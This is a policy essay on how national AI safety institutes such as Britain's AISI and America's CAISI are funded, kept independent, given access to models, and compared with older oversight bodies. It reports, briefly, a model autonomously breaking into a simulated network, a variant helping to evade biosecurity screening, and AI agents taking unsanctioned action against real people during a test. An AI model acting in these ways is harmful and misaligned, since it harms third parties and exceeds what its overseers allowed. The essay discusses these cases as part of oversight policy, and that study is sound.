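# AI security as a policy field of its own: how national AI safety institutes are funded and kept independent

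## What national AI safety institutes are, and what independence means for them

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, does or funds research on making them safe, and advises its government on the risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. These institutes work on AI security, meaning protection against serious harm from advanced AI, whether someone misuses a model for a cyber or biological attack or people lose control of the model. Some governments use the term more narrowly, for threats to national security. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

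National AI safety institutes are young. Governments pay for them, and a handful of companies own the models they need to test. Any proposal to give AI security its own budget and institution, as defence and food safety have, therefore raises the question of whether the institution's staff could report bad news about the government or the companies.

### One model's path from access to report

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 illustrates the institutes' work. OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the few companies, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. It offered the new model to outside testers, who used it before the public could, a practice called pre-deployment testing. In a September 2025 blog post, AISI described its collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary.

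AISI's cyber team tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The team used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model must break into alone, planning its attack and recovering when a step fails. AISI had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by the testers. The team ran the model with its cyber safeguards switched off because the aim was to measure what the model can do, and refusals of dangerous requests would hide that.

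GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result therefore does not prove that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company's network.

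OpenAI released the model on 17 November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and the risks it found. OpenAI graded the model itself, under its own rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as having "determined" that the model meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the top level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), written for an earlier model, Critical means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and devise new attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without a person guiding each step. The November card also has a section on misaligned behaviour that AISI had found, so the developer's own document made some of the institute's work public on release day.

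AISI published its own account of the cyber test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on 1 December, two weeks after the release. The institute agreed with OpenAI's rating.

OpenAI did not need AISI's consent at any stage, and that is the main difference between an institute and a regulator. A medicines regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale, attaches conditions, and can punish a company that breaks them. An institute measures and reports, and the developer decides what to do. Testers' findings can still lead a developer to change its product. SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risk, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with one layer of protection turned off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio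 reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request, though SecureBio could not have forced it to do so. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix mattered as a second line of defence.

The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but it can demand information from developers and impose sanctions too, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Because of these powers, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, did not count the AI Office as a safety institute. The think tank's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) argues that a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win the trust of the companies it examines.

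Testing is the institutes' core job, but they do other work too. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation. AISI has done all three. It released its testing software, Inspect, for free in April 2024, announced funding for 60 alignment research projects in February 2026, and published its view of good technical practice for frontier developers in October 2026. In late 2024 it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. The work also carries risks, and in 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

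Private testers can do much of this. One reason to still have a state body, according to the OECD essay, is that some tests bear on national security, and only officials with the right clearance may handle the material.

### How the institutes began

In April 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. That November it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into an AI safety institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan set up its institute in February 2024.

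The British and American governments wanted to move quickly, so they set up their institutes without waiting for legislation. British ministers wanted what CFG calls a "startup within government" that could hire researchers from the companies quickly. A minister can create such a unit in weeks, whereas an act of parliament takes a year or more. However, a later minister can abolish the unit just as fast.

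The institutes soon began to work together. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and exchange staff. At a summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network of institutes. Its first meeting was set for 21 November 2024 in San Francisco (Iyer, 2024, *From Safety to Innovation*). The network still meets, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. It has dropped "safety" from its name, as have its two founding institutes, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

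### When a subject becomes a policy field

Political scientists call a policy field a "policy domain." Edward Laumann and David Knoke, in *The Organizational State* (1987), studied energy and health policy in the United States and defined a domain as a set of actors who take one another into account because they are all trying to shape policy on the same bounded problem. Paul Burstein's review *Policy Domains* (1991) adds that the boundaries are a product of politics. Environmental policy is an example. Until 1970 the US government handled air pollution through its health department, pesticides through agriculture and water quality largely through the interior department. That year President Nixon moved all three into a new Environmental Protection Agency, which brought people who had worked on separate problems into one field.

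In government, such a field leaves visible signs:

- a minister or committee who answers for the subject
- a budget line, ideally a dedicated one, which the host department cannot freely spend on something else
- a law that sets out duties and powers
- a body of expert staff who make careers in it

The list is a useful check, but a subject can meet every item and still lack coherence. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave homeland security a cabinet department, a founding statute and a very large budget. Peter May, Ashley Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne nevertheless called the result "anemic" in *Constructing Homeland Security* (2011). The agencies inside the department kept their old missions and allies, and the shared idea of homeland security was too weak to unite them. Congress added to the problem by dividing oversight of the department among many committees and subcommittees,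 of which the 9/11 Commission counted 88.

AI security has its own experts, which is one sign of a distinct policy field. AISI alone reports more than 100 technical staff. The other signs are patchier and differ by country. Environmental policy was made up of several older subjects in 1969, and a sceptic could say that AI security is also really several older subjects (cyber defence, biosecurity, product safety) applied to a new technology.

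### Independence on paper and in practice

Research on independent regulators offers the best tools for defining what independence means for a safety institute. In *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (2008) and earlier papers, Fabrizio Gilardi measured formal independence, which is the independence that a law or founding document grants. His index runs from 0 to 1 and averages scores under five headings: the terms of the agency's head, the terms of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. On length of term, a head appointed for more than eight years scores 1 and a head with no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi argues that politicians give power away to make their promises credible. Investors in a telephone network, for example, will more readily believe a promise of stable rules if ministers cannot change the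 rules at will.

In *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti then examined whether formal guarantees make regulators independent in practice, meaning how far they run their daily business without interference. He treated independence from politicians and independence from the regulated companies separately. Comparing agencies across Western Europe, he found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The agency's age, the number of political actors able to block a change in the law, and membership of a European network of regulators all mattered.

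In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015), a study of over 700 senior appointments in 16 West European countries, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found that the more independence the law gave an agency, the more likely its top posts were to go to people with ties to a governing party. Ministers who could no longer give an agency orders took more care over whom they appointed to run it.

However, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, in *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), measured independence by the turnover of agency heads and found that formal legal guarantees did make a difference. The two results are compatible, because a statute can protect a director from dismissal without determining the director's loyalties. An AI institute's founding document is therefore evidence of independence, but weak evidence until a dispute has tested it.

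Gilardi's index also needs some adjustment to fit these institutes. An institute with no regulatory powers would score close to zero under the last heading, however independent it was. It has knowledge instead of powers, so the relevant questions are whether it can get that knowledge and whether it can publish it.

### Five tests, with older bodies as illustrations

An institute's independence depends on who can abolish or redirect it, who sets its budget, who appoints and removes its head, who can stop it publishing, and who can refuse it access to models. Older public bodies have faced all of these problems.

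How easily a government can abolish or redirect an institute depends mostly on whether it has a statutory footing, meaning that an act of the legislature sets its existence, duties and powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Its investigations repeatedly led back to the department's own aviation regulator, and in 1974 Congress passed an act that made the board a separate agency. Like an AI institute, the board has no regulatory powers and can only make recommendations. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its position is roughly that of the American board before the 1974 act. A statute delays abolition more than it prevents it. British ministers announced in 2010 that they would scrap the Audit Commission, which checked the accounts of English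 councils, but they needed an act to do so, and the commission lasted until 2015.

Cutting a public body's funding can end its work even when the law still protects it. Hungary created a fiscal council in 2008 to judge the government's budgets. After the council criticised a new government's plans in 2010, parliament removed its staff and nearly all its funding by the end of that year. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, was more similar to the AI institutes. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the act that established it.

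The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, which limits how long they can serve but does not protect them from removal. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The chair of Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has stronger protection because the finance minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or remove the chair.

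Statistics offices announce the date of each release in advance, so a minister who dislikes the inflation figure cannot delay it without people noticing. AI institutes have no equivalent safeguard. Companies decide when to release models, and if an institute tests one and publishes nothing, there is no missed publication date for outsiders to notice. Nor can outsiders tell whether officials blocked a report, the developer objected, or the team had other work.

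The older bodies' greatest advantage over AI safety institutes is access. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch sits inside the transport ministry, much as AISI sits inside its own department, but the law entitles its inspectors to the wreckage and the flight recorders, even if an airline or manufacturer objects. An AI developer can refuse access, or limit it by letting testers send questions to a finished model but not examine its internal workings or the version that existed before safety training. The OECD essay warns that thorough testing may need more than that. Governments can also restrict access. According to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and dropped the request only in October 2026. AISI's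 test of GPT-6.2 Astra began a month later.

### Independence from whom

Most of these tests concern the government, but the question of access mostly concerns the companies. The danger there is capture, the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to check. This can happen without bribery. Iyer notes that institutes need good relations with AI companies to see their models at all, which gives staff a standing reason to be agreeable. Institutes and companies also recruit from the same small pool of people. AISI advertises its senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could hardly do the work without them. Some staff have ties to both industry and government. Jade Leung came to AISI from OpenAI, and a British government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, lists her as both the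 institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. These ties are not evidence of bias, but they mean that on paper she is not independent of either the industry or the government.

A body that becomes more independent of government often becomes less independent of industry. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, gets about nine tenths of its income from fees that drug companies pay. This shields it from yearly negotiations over public budgets, and a government that disliked one of its opinions would have little money to withhold. But the agency depends on payments from the companies whose products it judges. Replacing the fees with tax money would make it less dependent on those companies and more dependent on governments.

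AI testers face a similar trade-off between independence from government and access to models. SecureBio answers to no minister, but a developer that disliked its findings could exclude it from the next round of testing. Companies are reluctant to exclude AISI, which does answer to a minister, partly because it has the authority of the state. Moving an institute out of government would protect it from politicians, but unless a law also gave it a right to see the models, it would have to rely on companies to grant access voluntarily and would have less leverage to persuade them.

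## The case for a separate policy field with its own budget and institution

People who want AI security to be its own policy field rarely want to take it out of government, but they disagree about how separate it should be. In the United States, some would keep CAISI where it is and give it more money, some would build a laboratory alongside it, and some would move it to another part of government. British MPs have asked mainly for legal powers. These proposals rest on four arguments, about information, expertise, responsibility and money, and not all of them support creating a new institution.

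### Information that markets do not supply

A government may need to know how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, or whether a foreign model contains a backdoor that makes it unsafe for a power grid. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, centred its 2026 case for a larger CAISI on this need. Developers know most about their own models, and competition gives them a reason to keep that knowledge secret. The information that becomes public circulates among specialists, while officials get occasional briefings that are too general to act on. Some questions, such as whether AI systems already running on classified government networks have exploitable flaws, go unanswered because nobody has the staff to investigate. IFP concludes that the government needs its own team with the skill and access to find answers that the market won't provide.

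The premise is only partly true. IFP concedes that industry already measures models' general abilities well, and it would assign few CAISI staff to that work. Private testers can also find dangerous weaknesses, as SecureBio did in GPT-6.2 Astra. Private testers are least useful when a test depends on secret knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons. IFP expects CAISI to build those tests with the energy and homeland security departments. The argument therefore justifies public money for a team of state testers, but the team could belong to almost any department with the right clearances.

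A bigger team would still see only what the companies chose to show it. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models or disclosure of incidents. The committee's MPs list ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of any power to halt a release. They want the government to keep and fund its expertise, but none of the ten gaps concerns AISI's place in government or who controls its budget. They treat missing information mostly as a problem to be solved by legislation.

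### CAISI's task list and its price

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an earlier announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI a long list of tasks. IFP sorted them into four kinds of work and estimated what each would cost if CAISI did all of it.

| Work | Examples | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing experts into government | Hiring leading researchers; joint research on how models work inside and how to control them | $3.5 million |
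| Building tests and standards | Tests for help with biological weapons and for hidden backdoors; standards for secure data centres | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring and running tests | Regular tests of American and foreign models; analysis of foreign AI use with the intelligence agencies | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results | Work in international standards bodies; coordination with industry | $10.2 million |

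These add up to $52 million. Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million a year, compared with the roughly $15 million CAISI had for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP also priced a "limited" CAISI at $26 million. It could test for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but it could not help companies protect their models from theft or add AI incidents to industry's response standards.

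Most of the money would go on staff. The estimate allows about $350,000 per employee, all costs included, and its percentages leave under $6 million a year for computing. Testing takes a lot of labour because staff have to try many set-ups to get a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved the problem, reached the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

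IFP estimated staffing by talking to people at testing organisations and comparing the results with bodies such as AISI. This gives a plausible price for the list of tasks, but it does not show that every task is worth doing. IFP acknowledges that the Action Plan only recommends these tasks, and another administration could drop half of them. A long list also does not require a separate agency, and IFP would fund all of the work inside NIST.

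### Scarce experts and the national AI laboratory

Few people can do this work, and if every ministry hires its own, none will have enough to test a frontier model properly. Supporters conclude that the government should gather its experts in one place and pay them enough to stay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also own shares in AI companies, which makes it even harder for the government to hire them.

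The proposed solution is a National AI Laboratory, which the Commerce Department would sponsor as a federally funded research and development centre. A federal agency funds such a centre, but a separate organisation, often a university or non-profit, runs it and employs the staff. Caltech, for example, manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Because the National AI Laboratory's researchers would not be civil servants, it could hire and pay them in ways that federal rules forbid at CAISI.

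Commerce would set the laboratory's aims in a renewable agreement of up to five years, and the laboratory would ideally choose its own projects within those aims. Its researchers would develop ways of measuring models, test foreign and American models for security flaws, and advise on standards and export controls. CAISI would stay inside government and check the work. The Federation of American Scientists describes two possible sizes. A pilot with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A full laboratory would be closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up.

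Such a laboratory would be freer from civil service rules than from the government, because the Commerce Department would fund it, set its aims and decide whether to renew the agreement. The proposal acknowledges problems elsewhere, including complaints that the Department of Energy micromanaged its laboratories and that agencies renewed contracts without properly considering the alternatives. The laboratory would also have to support exports of American AI, so its managers might hesitate to publish findings that put off foreign buyers.

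The scarcity of technical staff is still the best argument for a separate body, because pay rules depend on the employer and a bigger budget does not change them. But AISI has built up its technical staff inside a government department, and IFP points out that NIST already has powers to pay some senior scientists above the usual cap. Researchers also care about more than pay. The Federation of American Scientists notes that top researchers have been seeking university posts at drastically lower salaries so that they can choose their own research. Many of them want to publish, and CAISI is badly placed to attract them because it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

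### Risks that no ministry owns

A model that can find software flaws, explain how to grow a pathogen and escape its operators' control concerns the ministries of defence, health, industry and the interior. Each has other duties that come first, which leaves nobody responsible for the whole problem. Supporters of a separate policy field think someone should have that responsibility.

The American response to Claude Mythos Preview fits this description. The Anthropic model's hacking ability alarmed officials in April 2026. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

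In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate the many regulators that deal with AI. It calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. However, the harms it describes are sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. These are reasons to regulate AI in general, and the new regulator's staff might spend little time on cyber attacks or loss of control.

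Recent steps in Congress would leave AI security with the agencies that now share it, though several proposals would get those agencies to work together. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing across federal agencies (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A bipartisan bill would set up a single review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). In November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus that plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers after AI incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

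Divided responsibility is therefore a reason for better coordination, and a reason for a new body only where coordination fails. Hannigan (2019), a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, describes how it can fail in *Organising a Government for Cyber*. In his experience, ministers given charge of a cross-cutting problem tend to be junior and lack leverage even over their own departments. A cabinet committee did work for cyber security after 2010, under William Hague, a foreign secretary who was close to the prime minister. Such an arrangement depends on who holds the post. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, is better placed than most of his predecessors in such roles because since July 2026 he has attended Cabinet and held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

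### Money inside a host department

A minister who has to find savings will look first at work that is marginal to the department's main purpose. If AI security is funded from the department's general budget, it will eventually lose money to that purpose, so supporters want it to have a dedicated budget.

CAISI's host exists to promote American business. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers have therefore considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. A more modest bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would put CAISI into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

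Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants more funding but would keep CAISI within NIST. In April, it and 25 other organisations, including IFP and the software company Workday, asked the House Appropriations Committee to increase NIST's funding. Congress had allotted $10 million of that funding to CAISI. Their letter relies on NIST's reputation of more than a century as a trusted and impartial authority on technical standards. A new agency would lack that reputation and would need it, because companies let CAISI test their models voluntarily.

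A dedicated budget gives only partial protection. IFP suggests that if Congress does not provide more money, NIST's leaders could use their discretion over a research account of about $1.1 billion to add to CAISI's funding. They could use the same discretion to take money away. A budget also does not give an institute influence over government decisions. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government blocked them in 2026, but according to Transformer, its findings seem to have had little influence.

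Moving CAISI to a security department would replace one set of competing priorities with another. Hannigan writes that many staff at GCHQ, where gathering intelligence came first, regarded a posting to the arm that protected government systems as a step down. That arm later became the core of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a close precedent for what supporters of a separate AI security field want.

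### Cyber security as a precedent

*The UK cyber security strategy* (2013), a report from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, counted fifteen British government organisations working on cyber security before the merger. Hannigan recalls that very few of the people involved had deep technical skills, and that when a large attack came it was unclear which body should handle it. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, told the finance minister, George Osborne, that industry was getting advice from too many places. Many departments wanted to keep control of their own areas, so they favoured housing their teams together and coordinating them, as Australia was doing, but ministers wanted a stronger arrangement.

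The UK government chose to merge existing cyber security bodies into a new National Cyber Security Centre. Hancock (2016), as Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the centre would open that October as part of GCHQ. It absorbed GCHQ's information security arm, a cyber assessment unit, the national computer emergency response team, and the cyber staff of an MI5 unit that advised on protecting infrastructure. The police kept responsibility for cyber crime. The government decided against making the centre a regulator because companies would share less information with a body that could punish them.

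The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was cheap to set up but far more expensive to run. The National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) records £15 million for the changes needed to establish the centre, and more than 600 of its staff transferred from GCHQ. The centre accounted for 42 per cent of the £632 million that the national programme spent in its first three years, or about £265 million, although some of that went on to other bodies such as the National Crime Agency. Staff counts for the centre differ, with the auditors giving 860 in 2019 and Hannigan about 740. Hannigan also describes its funding as opaque, partly because some of it comes through the budget for the intelligence agencies.

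The auditors judged that the government had set the centre up successfully. The centre issued technical guidance within 24 hours of WannaCry, the attack that disrupted the health service in May 2017. Its tools blocked 54.5 million fake emails in a year, and Britain's share of global phishing attacks fell from 5.3 per cent in June 2016 to 2.2 per cent in December 2018. But criminals adapted to the new defences, and the centre was still working out how large the problem was to begin with. The auditors could not say whether the wider programme would give value for money. Their figures also do not show what the fifteen bodies might have achieved with the same money and better coordination.

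The centre's funding shows that a named budget is not always safe. The cyber programme had its own named budget of £1.3 billion, but in the programme's first two years the Treasury lent or transferred £169 million of it to other purposes, 37 per cent of the planned funding for that period. Counter-terrorism received £100 million as a loan, and the rest went permanently to a secure government computer network and a troubled online identity scheme. This delayed work on understanding the cyber threat. The National Audit Office put part of the blame on the lack of a business case. Officials had never worked out what the whole programme needed, which made its funding harder to defend. A costed task list like the one IFP drew up for CAISI would have helped them.

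A central body also could not make other departments do their part. In 2025 the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* found that departments were using at least 228 outdated computer systems, and that more than half of the cyber security posts in several departments were vacant. *NAO report reveals severe cyber threat to UK government*, a summary of the audit by the trade body ADS, reports that officials still did not sufficiently understand how the departments' roles differed from the centre's, and that some departments had cut back their cyber work to save money.

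The cyber centre precedent supports bringing scattered experts together, and it shows that this can work inside an existing agency, under a chief executive who reports to the agency's director. Britain and the United States have already done much of this for AI by building AISI and CAISI, so they would gain less from another reorganisation. The cyber centre also started with GCHQ's secret data on attacks and developed tools to block some attacks itself. An AI institute of the same size would start with less information because it would rely on developers for access.

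### Why AI and not every new technology

If scarce experts, secretive companies and divided responsibility are enough to justify an institute, then quantum computing, gene editing and drones could each have one too. Governments would end up with dozens of small institutes, each defending its own budget.

Under American procurement rules, an agency must show that no existing source can effectively meet a need before it sponsors a research centre to do so. The Federation of American Scientists applies this test to AI. The Software Engineering Institute has deep expertise but works on defence. The cyber security centre that the non-profit MITRE runs for NIST does not evaluate models in general, and the national laboratories at Los Alamos and Berkeley mainly use AI for scientific discovery. A separate institution for drones would be harder to justify under this test, because drones are aircraft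 and aviation regulators already have inspectors, legal powers and a budget for aircraft.

AI is also changing unusually fast. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, in AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. An official who follows the subject alongside other duties will soon be out of date. This supports having a standing team, but also not fixing its duties too tightly in law.

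The test is too easy to pass, because the agency that wants a new centre also makes the case for it. Since CAISI already exists, supporters of a laboratory have to explain what the laboratory could do that a better-funded CAISI could not. A time limit would make that question harder to avoid. Agreements with American research centres run for at most five years before renewal. In 2019 the National Audit Office recommended a similar approach to cyber security, with shorter programmes for changing risks and some established work moved into departments' ordinary budgets. On the same terms, an AI institute would keep its separate budget only while it could show that nobody else could do its work.

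## The case for using existing regulators, security agencies or private auditors instead

Existing organisations could do much of an AI institute's work. Regulators of banks and medicines have legal powers that no institute has, intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers can do, and private testing firms can pay market salaries. People who favour any of these options doubt that AI security needs its own institution.

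### Regulating AI where people use it

The same language model can summarise a novel, screen job applicants or suggest a dose of medicine, and what can go wrong depends on the use. A medicines regulator knows how doctors and patients misuse products, and it already has the power to act. Supporters of using existing regulators therefore argue that governments should teach them about AI, because a new AI body would need years to learn about medicine, banking and employment.

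British ministers broadly agree. In January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that data protection, competition, equality and sector rules already apply to AI, and that the government wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government witness told a committee that existing liability law treats AI no differently from linear regression, a much older statistical method (UK Parliament transcript). The Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator in a debate that June. He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

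The Trump administration took a similar position in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on industry-led standards and regulators with subject expertise. It made a partial exception for national security, where it wanted the relevant agencies to have enough technical staff to understand frontier models.

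Finance is a good example of what existing regulators can do. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the British Treasury said in reply to a report by Parliament's Treasury Committee that regulated firms must already manage technology risks to consumers and financial stability, including risks from AI. A bank supervisor can examine the data that a lender feeds into a model, the staff who can overrule it and the complaints that follow, while an institute that tests only the model sees none of these.

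But the committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation puts a supplier under the financial regulators' oversight, because a fault at one supplier could hit many banks at once. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence. Until it designates them, a supervisor can tell a bank to stop using a faulty model but has little power over the company that built it.

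Supporters of a separate institute make a more general version of this point. Foundation models cross all sectors, as the law firm Bird & Bird acknowledges in its commentary *AI regulation in the UK*. If a dozen regulators each tested the same model for hidden backdoors, they would repeat the same expensive work. Some dangers also arise outside any regulated setting. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack holds no licence that a regulator could withdraw. Similarly, the AI agents that acted against real people during one of AISI's cyber tests in 2026 were not being used in a bank or a hospital.

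This reply works for the most capable models, and British ministers partly accept it. In February 2026 Narayan said that AISI's research on security risks complements regulation at the point of use, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The argument in Britain is therefore mostly about how large and powerful the institute should be.

Standards bodies are another alternative, and IAPS records the criticism that safety institutes duplicate their work. Iyer gives the usual answer, that multilateral organisations are often too slow for AI and that some overlap does no harm. The criticism matters less in the United States, where CAISI is already part of the national standards agency.

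A review of serious AI incidents could help settle the question. For each incident, the reviewers would ask whether a sector regulator had the legal power to prevent it, and whether its staff knew enough to use that power. Frequent gaps in knowledge would support a shared testing team, but if regulators often lacked the legal power, that would support new legislation, and a testing institute alone would not help much. The reviewers would also need to look at regulators' workload. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a Lords exchange in which one peer said that the government was placing most of the burden of AI regulation on sector regulators, and that a cyber security bill would create new burdens.

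### Harms that "security" leaves out

Most people are more likely to encounter an unfair hiring system than a pathogen designed with AI. A policy field built around catastrophic risks may give little money or attention to discrimination, working conditions and consumer fraud. Under Illinois's new AI law, for example, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A recruitment tool that rejected a million applicants because of their race would not qualify.

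This criticism grew in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute and his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations.

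Kyle replied, in a statement published by UK Parliament, that the new name matched the priorities on which the institute's staff had always worked. That is hard to reconcile with what Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, promised at its launch, which was that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Kyle gave a better answer in the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), where he told a select committee that others in government were dealing with bias and freedom of speech. Someone turned down for a job by a biased system needs equality law and a tribunal, which cyber testers can't offer.

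But dividing the work only helps if the other bodies have the staff and money to do their part, and Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan. If budgets show that the equality and data protection regulators spent more on AI after February 2025, narrowing the institute's work did little harm, but if nobody took over what it dropped, the critics were right.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the AI industry, raised a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she worried that it would examine the models superficially and declare them fit for use too soon, and she wanted testing "insulated from industry partnerships." Her complaint is about weak security work, which a more independent institute could address.

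Not all of these critics trust existing regulators. Westminster Brief records that a speaker in the Lords, calling for a cross-sector AI law, quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the British government's approach as "chronically insufficient". A critic can think both that AISI's remit is too narrow and that leaving bias to the current regulators is not enough.

### Putting security officials in charge

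An AI test result can be useful to an attacker. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and foreign eavesdropping agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

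An institute that published everything promptly might have told hostile governments where to look months before anyone could install a defence. Supporters of putting security agencies in charge add that many of the worst threats come from states, and that code-breakers and intelligence analysts can best judge whether a model would give a foreign agency something new. These specialists also work for far larger organisations than CAISI. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models, and that tens of thousands of people work at the Maryland compound where it is based. Most of them presumably do other work.

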